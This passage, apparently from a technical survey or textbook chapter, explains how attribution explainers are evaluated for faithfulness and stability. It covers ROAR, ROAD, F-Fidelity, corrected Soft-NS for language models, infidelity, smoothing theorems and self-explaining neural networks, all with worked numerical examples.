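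"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested explainers at five levels of feature removal, from 10% to 90%, on ImageNet, a bird dataset and a food dataset. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of features, and in some cases did worse. The SmoothGrad variants SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random, but ordinary SmoothGrad did not.

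ROAR requires training new networks for every explainer at every level of removal, which is partly why Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their study. They also note that ROAR gives each explainer a single score for a whole dataset, so it cannot identify which individual attributions to trust.

The more serious difficulty is that the retrained network has different weights and may rely on different features. In the earlier example of a model that uses only the first of two identical thermometers, the correct attribution is $(1, 0)$. If an evaluator removes the first reading and retrains, the new model learns to use the second and its accuracy is unchanged. The wrong attribution $(0, 1)$ leads the evaluator to remove the second reading instead, and accuracy is again unchanged. ROAR therefore gives both attributions the same score. It measures how much information about the label the remaining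 features contain, which depends on the data as well as the explainer. Using ROAR to judge an explanation of the original model requires assuming that the retrained model uses the same evidence.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens and Retraining* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses redundancy by removing a few words, retraining, computing fresh attributions from the new model, and repeating. In the thermometer example, the first round would remove the first reading and the second round would find the other. This separates the two attributions, but each round of retraining produces a new model to explain.

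### Filling the gaps without retraining

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed region. If an explainer highlights the strokes of a handwritten 7 and the evaluator paints them grey, the grey area still has the shape of a 7. A good explainer could therefore score badly under ROAR, because the retrained network can still recognise the digit. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) find that the information about the class in the shape of the removed region strongly affects the results of pixel-removal tests.

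Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills the gaps with values that blend into the surrounding image. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four at the corners, and adds a little noise. If the side neighbours have the value 0.6 and the corner neighbours 0.3, the average is 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. The blending makes the outline of the filled region harder to detect and the image less strange, so the evaluator can test the original network without retraining. This saves up to 99% of the computation, and Rong and colleagues report that different ways of running the test agree better with ROAD.

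Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours has a clear advantage over ROAR because it tests the original model instead of a retrained one. However, it also restores any information that can be inferred from the neighbours. Removing one pixel from a patch of blue sky replaces it with nearly the same blue, so the output hardly changes even if the network relied on that pixel. The method also depends on neighbouring pixels having similar colours. Words and patient records have no such structure, so they need a separate imputation model, which can introduce its own errors.

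### Training models to tolerate masking

Another approach, used by Hase and colleagues, is to mask random parts of the training texts while keeping the original labels, so that the model learns to classify incomplete inputs. They then explain and test this same model, unlike ROAR, which tests a different model from the one it explains. They compared five ways of removing words and found that some produce stranger inputs than others.

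One study used six text-classification datasets to compare LIME, Integrated Gradients and other explainers with methods that search directly for the words giving the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Only one method, a local search introduced in the study, consistently beat random search. It led the next-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 points on comprehensiveness. These results show that the usual explainers leave a good deal of room for improvement on these measures. They don't prove that the local search explains the model better in any wider sense, because a method that optimises a measure should do well on it.

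Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) apply the idea to language models pretrained to fill in masked words. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, they fine-tune the model on texts with between none and all of their words masked, then use statistical tests to check that masked texts are no longer unusual inputs for it. They did this for 16 datasets and tested nine explainers. The explainers that work by masking words became consistently more faithful, presumably because their calculations no longer relied on unusual inputs.

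This repair suits developers who can decide how to train their model. An auditor who receives a finished model cannot use it without changing the model being audited. Training this way may also change which features the model relies on. If the first thermometer is sometimes removed during training, the model can perform better by learning to use the second. It may then come to resemble the max function, where removing either input alone has little effect.

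In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) offer a compromise for models that are already trained. They fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and use it only for testing, while the attributions still come from the original. Because the masks don't depend on any explainer, the copy cannot learn the pattern of features that a particular explainer removes, and one copy can be used to test them all. During the test they remove only a random part of the highlighted features, so that the amount missing stays within the range used in fine-tuning.

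The F-Fidelity paper tested its measure by adding increasing amounts of noise to good explainers and checking whether the scores ranked the degraded versions correctly. F-Fidelity did this better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. The result still depends on the assumption that the fine-tuned copy makes predictions in the same way as the original, which is more plausible than it would be for a network trained from scratch.

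### Controlling retained information in language models

Deleting words raises the same problem for large language models, so some evaluators remove words at random, with probabilities taken from the attribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in two such measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, as applied to decoder-only models such as Llama. These models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

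Both measures need scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, the soft version of sufficiency, each token's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) survives with probability $s_i$ and otherwise becomes zero. The evaluator then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

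$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big[\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

Let $H_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when tokens survive with probability $s_i$, and $H_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when they survive with probability $1 - s_i$. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{drop}}}{H_0}.$$

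Higher values are better for both metrics. Soft-NS is flawed because the expected number of tokens it keeps is the sum of the attribution scores. An explainer that gives every token a high score therefore keeps more of the text, so the output changes less. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the gradient kept 18 to 21. The random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. Only Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM scored higher, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

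Their correction fixes the expected share of surviving tokens at a target $\pi$. It raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average becomes $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one explainer scores four words $(0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and another scores them $(0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7)$. The first keeps 1.2 words on average and the second keeps 3. With $\pi = 0.3$, the first set needs no change, while the second needs $\alpha \approx 4.6$ and becomes about $(0.62, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19)$. Both now keep 1.2 words on average. They agree on which word matters most, but they still behave differently because the correction equalises the amount of text kept and not the contrast between the scores.

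Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples at each, and report the area under the curve. On the same film reviews, random scores fall from second place to last on the corrected Soft-NS. They get 0.551, while attention, the best explainer, gets 0.603. Random scores also come last on average over five datasets, for both Llama and Mistral. On Soft-NS, the correction removes the advantage of keeping more words.

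The corrected Soft-NC is less convincing. Grad-ELLM has the best average on both models, but random scores beat three of the eight explainers on Llama, and they beat every explainer on Mistral on one dataset of film-review sentences. Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, where values range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while those on the other four datasets are below 1. Without BoolQ, its average ranks fourth, behind DeepLIFT, attention and value zeroing (which measures the effect of blanking out a token inside the model). A value above 1 means removing some of the text changed the output more than blanking all of it, which suggests the model was reacting to the strangeness of the damaged input. Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still differ from anything that occurs in natural text, so controlling the amount of retained text does not solve the off-distribution problem.

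## Infidelity and the trade-off between faithfulness and stability

Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity in the same paper as max-sensitivity. It treats the scores as slopes, uses them to predict how much the output will change when the input changes, and measures how wrong the predictions are. Unlike the correlation measures, it therefore penalises scores that are all ten times too large.

### How infidelity is defined

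$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi(x) - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The random perturbation $I$ is a vector of the amounts subtracted from each feature. The actual drop in the output is $f(x) - f(x-I)$, and the drop the attribution predicts is $I\cdot\phi(x)$, the sum of each feature's score times the amount subtracted from it. $\mathbb{E}_I$ averages the squared difference between the two drops over the perturbations. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means every prediction is right. Infidelity is in squared units of the output, so it can rank explainers only when they are tested on the same model and perturbations.

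The evaluator chooses the distribution of $I$. Setting $I_i = x_i - b_i$, where $b_i$ is the baseline value of feature $i$, and every other entry to zero removes that feature. Yeh and colleagues also suggest moving the whole input to a baseline, adding noise to that baseline, or drawing the baseline from several candidates.

The formula multiplies scores by changes in the input, so the scores must be slopes. Shapley values are contributions, so the evaluator first divides each one by $x_i - b_i$. This is impossible when a feature equals its baseline, as black pixels do when the baseline is zero. In that case, Yeh and colleagues skip the division and compare the summed contributions of the removed features directly with the drop in the model's output.

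For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1.01, 1.00)$ with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values $(0.51, 0.50)$ become slopes of about $(0.505, 0.5)$. Suppose the evaluator removes $x_1$, $x_2$ or both, with equal probability:

| Removed | Actual drop | Gradient (1, 0) predicts | Shapley slopes predict | Constant (0.5, 0.5) predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.505 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
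| Both | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.005 |
| **Infidelity** | | **0.333** | **0.167** | **0.165** |

The gradient makes one large error and the Shapley values make two errors half that size, so squaring penalises the gradient more. The constant explainer, which does not use the model at all, has the best score by a small margin.

The constant explainer scores best at this input because it happens to be nearly right there. At $(2, 0.5)$, the same three removals give it an infidelity of 0.292, compared with 0.083 for the gradient and 0.042 for the Shapley values. An evaluator therefore has to average infidelity over many inputs to expose a constant explainer.

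### The best explanation as a least-squares solution

Once the perturbations are fixed, finding the attribution with the lowest infidelity is an ordinary regression problem: fit the output drops as a linear function of the perturbations, with no constant term. Setting the derivative with respect to $\phi$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\,\phi = \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big],$$

and therefore

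$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big].$$

The matrix $II^{\top}$ contains the products $I_iI_j$. Its average over perturbations shows which features change together, and inverting this average separates their effects. The inverse exists only if the perturbations span the whole feature space.

With $c_1$ and $c_2$ as the contributions, the equations for the three removals above become $2c_1 + c_2 = 1.02$ and $c_1 + 2c_2 = 1.01$. Their solution, $(0.343, 0.333)$, has an infidelity of 0.111, the lowest of any attribution. The infidelity can't reach zero because no sum of two separate scores can match an output that barely changes when either number is removed but vanishes when both are.

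The drop $f(x) - f(x-I)$ equals $I$ multiplied by the average gradient along the line from $x - I$ to $x$. Integrated Gradients computes this same average, with $x - I$ as the baseline, before multiplying it by $I$. Yeh and colleagues can therefore write $\phi^*$ as a weighted average of these gradients over many baselines, much as SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Particular perturbations recover familiar explainers:

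- **Gradient.** Change one randomly chosen feature by a small amount $\epsilon$. The best score for feature $i$ is the output drop divided by $\epsilon$, which tends to the partial derivative as $\epsilon$ shrinks.
- **Occlusion.** Remove one randomly chosen feature completely. The best contribution is the drop that its removal causes.
- **Shapley values.** Remove groups of features, giving each group of size $k$ a weight proportional to $\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$. With four features, each single feature and each group of three gets a weight of 1/4, and each pair gets 1/8.

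The Shapley weight is infinite for the group that contains every feature, so it isn't strictly a probability distribution. In practice, this infinite weight requires the contributions to add up to the whole output change, and the other groups determine how to divide that change among the features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses the same weighted fit.

With only two features, a single number controls the move from occlusion to Shapley values. Let the removal of both features count $w$ times as much as each single removal. The best contributions in the running example are then

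$$(0.01 + t,\; t), \qquad t = \frac{w}{1+2w}.$$

At $w = 0$ this is the occlusion attribution $(0.01, 0)$, and at $w = 1$ it is the $(0.343, 0.333)$ found above. As $w$ grows without limit, it approaches the Shapley values $(0.51, 0.50)$.

If the evaluator uses only one perturbation, the matrix has no inverse and many attributions tie for the lowest infidelity. For example, if that perturbation moves the whole input to the baseline, every explainer with the completeness property, including Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, has zero infidelity.

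### Choosing the perturbations partly chooses the winner

If an explainer solves the least-squares problem for a set of perturbations, no other explainer can have lower infidelity on that set. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution: the perturbation distribution, the value function, the reference, the path and the rule for passing scores through a network. Measuring infidelity also requires choosing a perturbation distribution for the test.

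In the running example, the gradient had the worst infidelity of the three explanations under removals, but its infidelity is exactly 0 if each feature instead changes by at most 0.004. The first number then always stays larger, so the output changes exactly as much as $x_1$ does. If the changes are uniformly distributed, the Shapley slopes and the constant score about 0.0000026 and 0.0000027. These scores are small because the changes are small, but each is about half of the mean squared change in the output.

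Yeh and colleagues designed two new explainers by choosing perturbations and solving for $\phi^*$. The noisy-baseline explainer replaces the whole image with a black image plus random noise. The square-removal explainer deletes random square patches, because deleting scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. On MNIST, the noisy-baseline explainer had an infidelity of 0.51 on its own perturbations, compared with 4.12 for the gradient and 2.75 for Integrated Gradients. On square patches, the square-removal explainer had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for Kernel SHAP. On the Shapley perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

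These wins are guaranteed up to sampling error, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. The size of the gaps is still informative because it shows how badly an explainer designed for one kind of change predicts the effects of another. They multiplied each attribution by the factor that minimized its infidelity, so the published figures test the proportions between scores and not their absolute size. In the running example with removals, this rescaling would cut the gradient's infidelity to 0.167 and bring those of the Shapley values and the constant to about 0.111.

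Their user study gives better evidence that low infidelity can be useful. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied on the animal and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and guessed which half the model was using. For this study, the researchers defined the perturbation as removing one half of the picture.

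| Explainer | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Lowest-infidelity explanation | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing at random would be right half the time, so only the last explainer helped. The participants had to identify what the model used, and the researchers knew the answer from how they had trained it, so the study tested more than plausibility. But participants made only 32 guesses per explainer, and removing half the picture matches the question almost exactly. The result supports choosing perturbations that fit the question. It is weaker evidence about infidelity under perturbations chosen for convenience, which may also produce off-distribution inputs.

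### Why stability cannot certify an explanation

A constant explanation is perfectly stable, as Yeh and colleagues point out, so no stability threshold, however strict, can exclude it.

Explainers that partly depend on the model can have the same problem. Mixing any attribution with a constant that has 90% of the weight shrinks every change in the explanation to a tenth of its original size. The scores still depend on the model, but only weakly. A developer could reach any stability target by raising the constant's weight, without learning anything more about the model.

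A faithful explanation has to change where the model does, so Yeh and colleagues conclude that anyone who lowers sensitivity should check that infidelity also falls, or at least doesn't rise.

Infidelity and instability may fall together, because an explanation that changes much faster than the model must make wrong predictions somewhere nearby. At $(1.01, 1.00)$ the gradient predicts that removing $x_1$ will lower the model's output by 1.01, and at $(1.00, 1.01)$ it predicts no change. The true decreases, 0.01 and 0, are nearly equal, so the two predictions cannot both be close. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the worst infidelity near an input has a lower bound that depends on how much more the explanation varies than the model.

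### When smoothing improves both

A smoothed explanation averages the explanations of nearby inputs $z$, with weights given by a function $k$ called a kernel:

$$\phi_k(x) = \int \phi(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

With gradients and a Gaussian kernel, this is SmoothGrad. The first of two theorems by Yeh and colleagues concerns stability:

$$S_{\max}(\phi_k, x, r) \le \int S_{\max}(\phi, z, r)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

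Shifting the input shifts all its neighbours by the same amount, so the average explanation can change by no more than the individual explanations change on average. Averaging helps most when a few inputs have very unstable explanations and the rest do not. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement at every input. For example, the gradient of the max function is constant within a radius of 0.05 around $(1.2, 1.0)$, so its max-sensitivity there is 0. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 has a max-sensitivity of 0.14 at the same point, because some of its noisy samples fall on the other side of the function's corner.

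The second theorem concerns infidelity. Write $\Delta_x = f(x) - f(x-I)$ for the output drop at $x$, and $e_z = I\cdot\phi(z) - \Delta_x$ for the error when a neighbour's explanation predicts that drop. The theorem uses two constants:

$$C_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(\Delta_z - \Delta_x)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[e_z^2\big]}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(\mathbb{E}_z\,e_z)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[e_z^2\big]}.$$

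$C_1$ is small when the model responds to a perturbation in much the same way at all the neighbours, compared with how wrong their explanations are. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that survives averaging. It is never above 1, and it is small when some neighbours predict too much and others too little, so that their errors cancel. Taking the largest value of each constant over all inputs, the theorem states that

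$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \mathrm{INFD}(\phi, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

Smoothing is therefore guaranteed to bring infidelity below the neighbourhood's average if $C_2 < 1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt2$, but it actually requires $C_1 < 1/4$, because $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$ is positive only in that range. The guarantee is also relative to the neighbours' average infidelity, not the infidelity at $x$ itself, though they say the two are usually very close.

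Both conditions are easy to check near the corner of the max function, using the constants at that input alone. With a kernel much wider than the gap of 0.01 between the numbers but narrow compared with the numbers themselves, removing a feature has nearly the same effect at every neighbour, so $C_1$ is close to 0. About half the neighbours have the gradient $(1,0)$ and half have $(0,1)$. Their errors occur on different removals, and averaging halves the mean squared error, so $C_2$ is about 0.5. By the theorem, smoothing should cut the gradient's infidelity from 0.333 to about 0.167, and it does.

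The experiments averaged explanations over 200 random neighbours, with each pixel changed in value by up to 0.2. The table gives max-sensitivity and infidelity before and after smoothing. The MNIST rows use slopes and noisy-baseline perturbations, and the other rows use contributions and square patches.

| Data and explainer | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
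| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, guided backpropagation | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

Yeh and colleagues report that smoothing improved both measures for every explainer and dataset. None of the values got worse, but two are unchanged to two decimal places. Infidelity fell substantially on MNIST and slightly on ImageNet. The results also show a trade-off on ImageNet, where the square-removal explainer had by far the lowest infidelity (0.04) but the highest max-sensitivity (1.33).

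Smoothing can lower an explanation's infidelity, but too much smoothing raises it. On MNIST, increasing the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 decreased max-sensitivity, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Infidelity follows a similar pattern for the max function at $(2, 0.5)$ under the three removals. The plain gradient has an infidelity of 0.083, and SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 1 lowers it to 0.032. A standard deviation of 10 raises it to 0.232, because the explanation is then close to $(0.5, 0.5)$ whatever the input.

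Developers who can retrain the model can also reduce its curvature. Yeh and colleagues show that the bound $K$ on the Hessian, which limits the gradient's max-sensitivity to $Kr$, also limits its infidelity to $\frac{K^2}{2}\mathbb{E}\|I\|^4$, so less curvature lowers both limits. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, tends to reduce curvature. On MNIST it lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Infidelity may have fallen partly because the model's output changes less, since the measure isn't relative to the size of those changes.

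### A Lipschitz bound for SmoothGrad and C-LIME

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that smoothing limits how fast an explanation can change as the input changes. They studied SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws inputs from a Gaussian distribution around $x$ and fits a linear model to the outputs, without weighting the samples or limiting the number of features.

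With unlimited samples and the same noise, the two explainers give identical scores. If $a$ is a noisy copy of $x$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, both equal

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2},$$

the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. The paper then states that both explainers are Lipschitz continuous with constant

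$$L = \frac{\|\nabla f\|_{\max}}{2\sigma}.$$

Here $\|\nabla f\|_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the model's gradient at any input. The bound on how fast the explanation can change rises with this length and falls as the noise widens, because wider noise makes the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap more. The number of features does not appear in the bound.

The factor of 2 is a mistake. The proof uses the integral of the absolute difference between two probability densities as their total variation distance, which is half that integral. The corrected constant is $\|\nabla f\|_{\max}/\sigma$. The max function is a counterexample to the printed limit. Its steepest gradient has length 1, so the printed limit would be $0.5/\sigma$, but SmoothGrad's scores change at a rate of about $0.56/\sigma$ at the corner. The error doesn't affect the main conclusion, that a finite limit exists and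 shrinks as the noise widens.

The bound applies to the exact average, but a real explainer draws a limited number of samples. In tests on small neural networks, SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed closely after about 100 samples, and SmoothGrad was more stable than C-LIME with the same number of samples. The result doesn't cover standard LIME, so it doesn't contradict the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured.

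The bound does not measure faithfulness, and adding enough noise makes $L$ arbitrarily small. But if the perturbations $I$ used to measure infidelity are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, and the least-squares solution $\phi^*$ reduces to the covariance formula for SmoothGrad above. SmoothGrad therefore has the lowest possible infidelity for Gaussian perturbations with the same standard deviation as its own noise.

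### Evidence that stability can cost faithfulness

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) argue that an explainer may become less faithful as it becomes more stable. They prove that the stability of explanations depends on the stability of the model, so a stable model gives stable explanations "for free". This agrees with Yeh and colleagues' results on adversarial training. Combining an unstable model with a kernel gives strictly more stable explanations, but possibly less faithful ones. Tan and Tian prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explainers and four network designs.

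The reason is that SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function, the average of the model's output over noisy inputs. For the max function at $(1.01, 1.00)$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, that average is about 1.06, while the model returns 1.01. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) likewise describes SmoothGrad as removing fine, rapidly varying detail by explaining a surrogate for the model, which makes the map simpler but less faithful. If the model relies on that detail, the smoothed map leaves out part of the model's behavior.

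*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such measures, contrasts Yeh and colleagues' results with those of *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020). According to the survey, the SAM paper found that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. The survey concludes that faithfulness and stability sometimes conflict but need not, and recommends maximising stability subject to a requirement on faithfulness.

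The same explanations can look better or worse depending on the test. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces MeTFA, which approximates the median of the attribution maps of noisy inputs. On images, this slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explainers on the usual insertion and deletion tests, but raised it significantly on versions designed to withstand noise. The paper suggests that the unsmoothed maps had fitted fragile details of the network, which raised their scores on clean images. That is plausible, but a test that uses noise also favours an explainer that averages over noise.

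### How both findings can hold

The max function can reproduce the disagreement in full. Each noisy copy of the input has the gradient $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, so SmoothGrad's score for each number is the share of copies in which that number is larger. The table shows how the scores change with the noise. The third column gives the Lipschitz ratio for the inputs $(1.01, 1.00)$ and $(1.00, 1.01)$.

| Explanation | Scores | Ratio | Infidelity, removals | Infidelity, changes up to 0.004 (millionths) |
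|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | 100 | 0.333 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.01$ | (0.76, 0.24) | 52 | 0.211 | 0.6 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.1$ | (0.53, 0.47) | 5.6 | 0.166 | 2.4 |
| Constant | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.165 | 2.7 |

Each row is more stable than the one above. It is also more faithful when faithfulness is measured with removals, as Yeh and colleagues found, but less faithful when it is measured with tiny changes, as Tan and Tian warn. These claims conflict only if "faithful" has a single meaning that doesn't depend on the perturbations.

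The second smoothing theorem fails for the tiny changes because the model no longer responds to them in the same way at every neighbour. The output follows $x_1$ on one side of the corner and $x_2$ on the other. The neighbours' explanations therefore differ from the one at $x$, and $C_1$ is about 1, well above the limit of 1/4. Averaging then removes real differences in the model along with the instability.

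The noise used for smoothing should match the size of the input changes an engineer wants to understand, which means little or no smoothing for imperceptible changes. For Gaussian changes of standard deviation 0.1, for instance, SmoothGrad at $\sigma = 0.1$ has an infidelity of 0.0045, about half the plain gradient's 0.0089.

Some researchers prefer to set the trade-off between faithfulness and stability directly. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that any explanation method must balance faithfulness, stability, smoothness and complexity to suit the task. It measures stability by the differences between explanations of similar inputs, so those explanations have to be optimised together.

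The running pair illustrates such a choice. Suppose we choose the two explanations to minimise the sum of their squared distances from their true gradients plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance between them. The best pair is then $(1-s, s)$ and $(s, 1-s)$, with $s = \lambda/(1+2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0$ they are the two true gradients, at $\lambda = 1$ they are $(2/3, 1/3)$ and $(1/3, 2/3)$, and for very large $\lambda$ both approach $(0.5, 0.5)$. Here faithfulness means agreement with the slope at a single point, so any increase in stability reduces faithfulness.

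## How self-explaining networks build both properties in

Smoothing and similar repairs change the explanations of an already trained model. Developers can instead design a model, before training, to produce stable and faithful explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this with the self-explaining neural network (SENN), which computes its prediction from a small set of coefficients and presents the same coefficients as the explanation.

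### From linear regression to a SENN

"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" starts from linear regression, $f(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$, which it treats as interpretable for three reasons. Each input $x_i$ is a measurement with a clear meaning, each coefficient $\theta_i$ gives the direction and strength of that input's effect, and the terms are simply added, so a reader can consider each one separately. Three steps then make the model more powerful, each meant to keep these advantages.

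The first step is to let the coefficients depend on the input. Without the constant term, the model becomes $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$, where a neural network computes the coefficients $\theta(x)$. In a medical model, for example, the coefficient for age could be larger for smokers than for non-smokers.

The second step replaces raw features with concepts, because a single pixel means little to a person. Each concept $h_i(x)$ is a number for how strongly some higher-level property is present, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit:

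$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

An expert can define the concepts, or the network can learn them. Setting $h(x) = x$ brings back the raw features.

The last step replaces the sum with a more general function $g$ of the contributions $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$, although every experiment in the paper uses the sum. A classifier has a separate set of coefficients for each class, and the explanation uses those of the predicted class.

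A model of this kind counts as self-explaining if it meets five conditions:

- The function $g$ combines the contributions without letting them interact.
- Raising a contribution never lowers the output.
- Near any input, the coefficients change at most in proportion to the concepts.
- People can understand each concept.
- There are few concepts.

The condition on the coefficients resembles the local Lipschitz condition, but it measures distance between concepts instead of inputs. For every input $x_0$ there must be a radius $\delta$ and a constant $L$ such that

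$$\|\theta(x)-\theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x)-h(x_0)\| \quad\text{whenever}\quad \|x-x_0\|<\delta.$$

A plain sum meets both conditions on $g$. What counts as an understandable concept, or as a small number of them, depends on the application. Only the stability of the coefficients has to come from training.

### Why the form explains nothing by itself

We can write any function in the form $\theta(x)^\top x$. For $x \ne 0$, let

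$$\theta(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \theta(x)^\top x = \frac{f(x)\,\|x\|^2}{\|x\|^2} = f(x).$$

For the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$ at the point $(1,1)$, this gives the coefficients $(0.5, 0.5)$, the same wrong answer the constant explainer gives. The coefficients $(1, 0)$ and $(3, -2)$ produce the same output at that point, so a correct prediction does not show that the coefficients are right.

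The five conditions also allow this bad explanation. Its coefficients, $f(x)x/\|x\|^2$, vary smoothly wherever $x$ is not zero, which satisfies the stability condition, and combining two raw features by a sum satisfies the other four.

One of the paper's reviewers made a related objection. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the reviewer argued that computing $\theta(x)$ with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability" into that network. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, likewise warn that a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee meaningful attributions, because without constraints its values may reflect spurious correlations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola agree that the unconstrained model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, so they add a term to the training loss.

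### The gradient-matching penalty

In linear regression, a coefficient is also a slope, so if $x_i$ rises by one unit, the output rises by $\theta_i$. The gradient-matching penalty pushes a SENN's coefficients to be slopes with respect to its concepts.

Suppose first that the coefficients were constant. The output would then depend on $x$ only through the concepts $z = h(x)$, and the chain rule would give

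$$\nabla_x f = \nabla_z f \cdot J_h(x),$$

where $J_h(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of each concept with respect to each input. The goal is for $\theta(x)$ to equal $\nabla_z f$, which is hard to enforce directly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore put $\theta(x)$ in its place and penalise the mismatch between the two sides:

$$\mathcal L_\theta = \big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x)\big\|.$$

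Standard software can compute all three quantities. With raw features, $J_h$ is the identity matrix and the penalty is the distance between the gradient and the coefficients. In the example $f(x) = x_1$, the penalty is 0.71 for the coefficients $(0.5, 0.5)$ and 0 for the correct ones, $(1,0)$.

A model with one input and one concept shows the role of $J_h$. Its concept is $h(x) = x^2$ and its coefficient is $\theta(x) = x$, so its output is $x^3$. At $x = 1$, the output rises 3 units per unit of $x$ and the concept rises 2, which is the value of $J_h$. The output therefore rises 1.5 units per unit of the concept, but the coefficient is only 1, so the penalty is $|3 - 1\times 2| = 1$.

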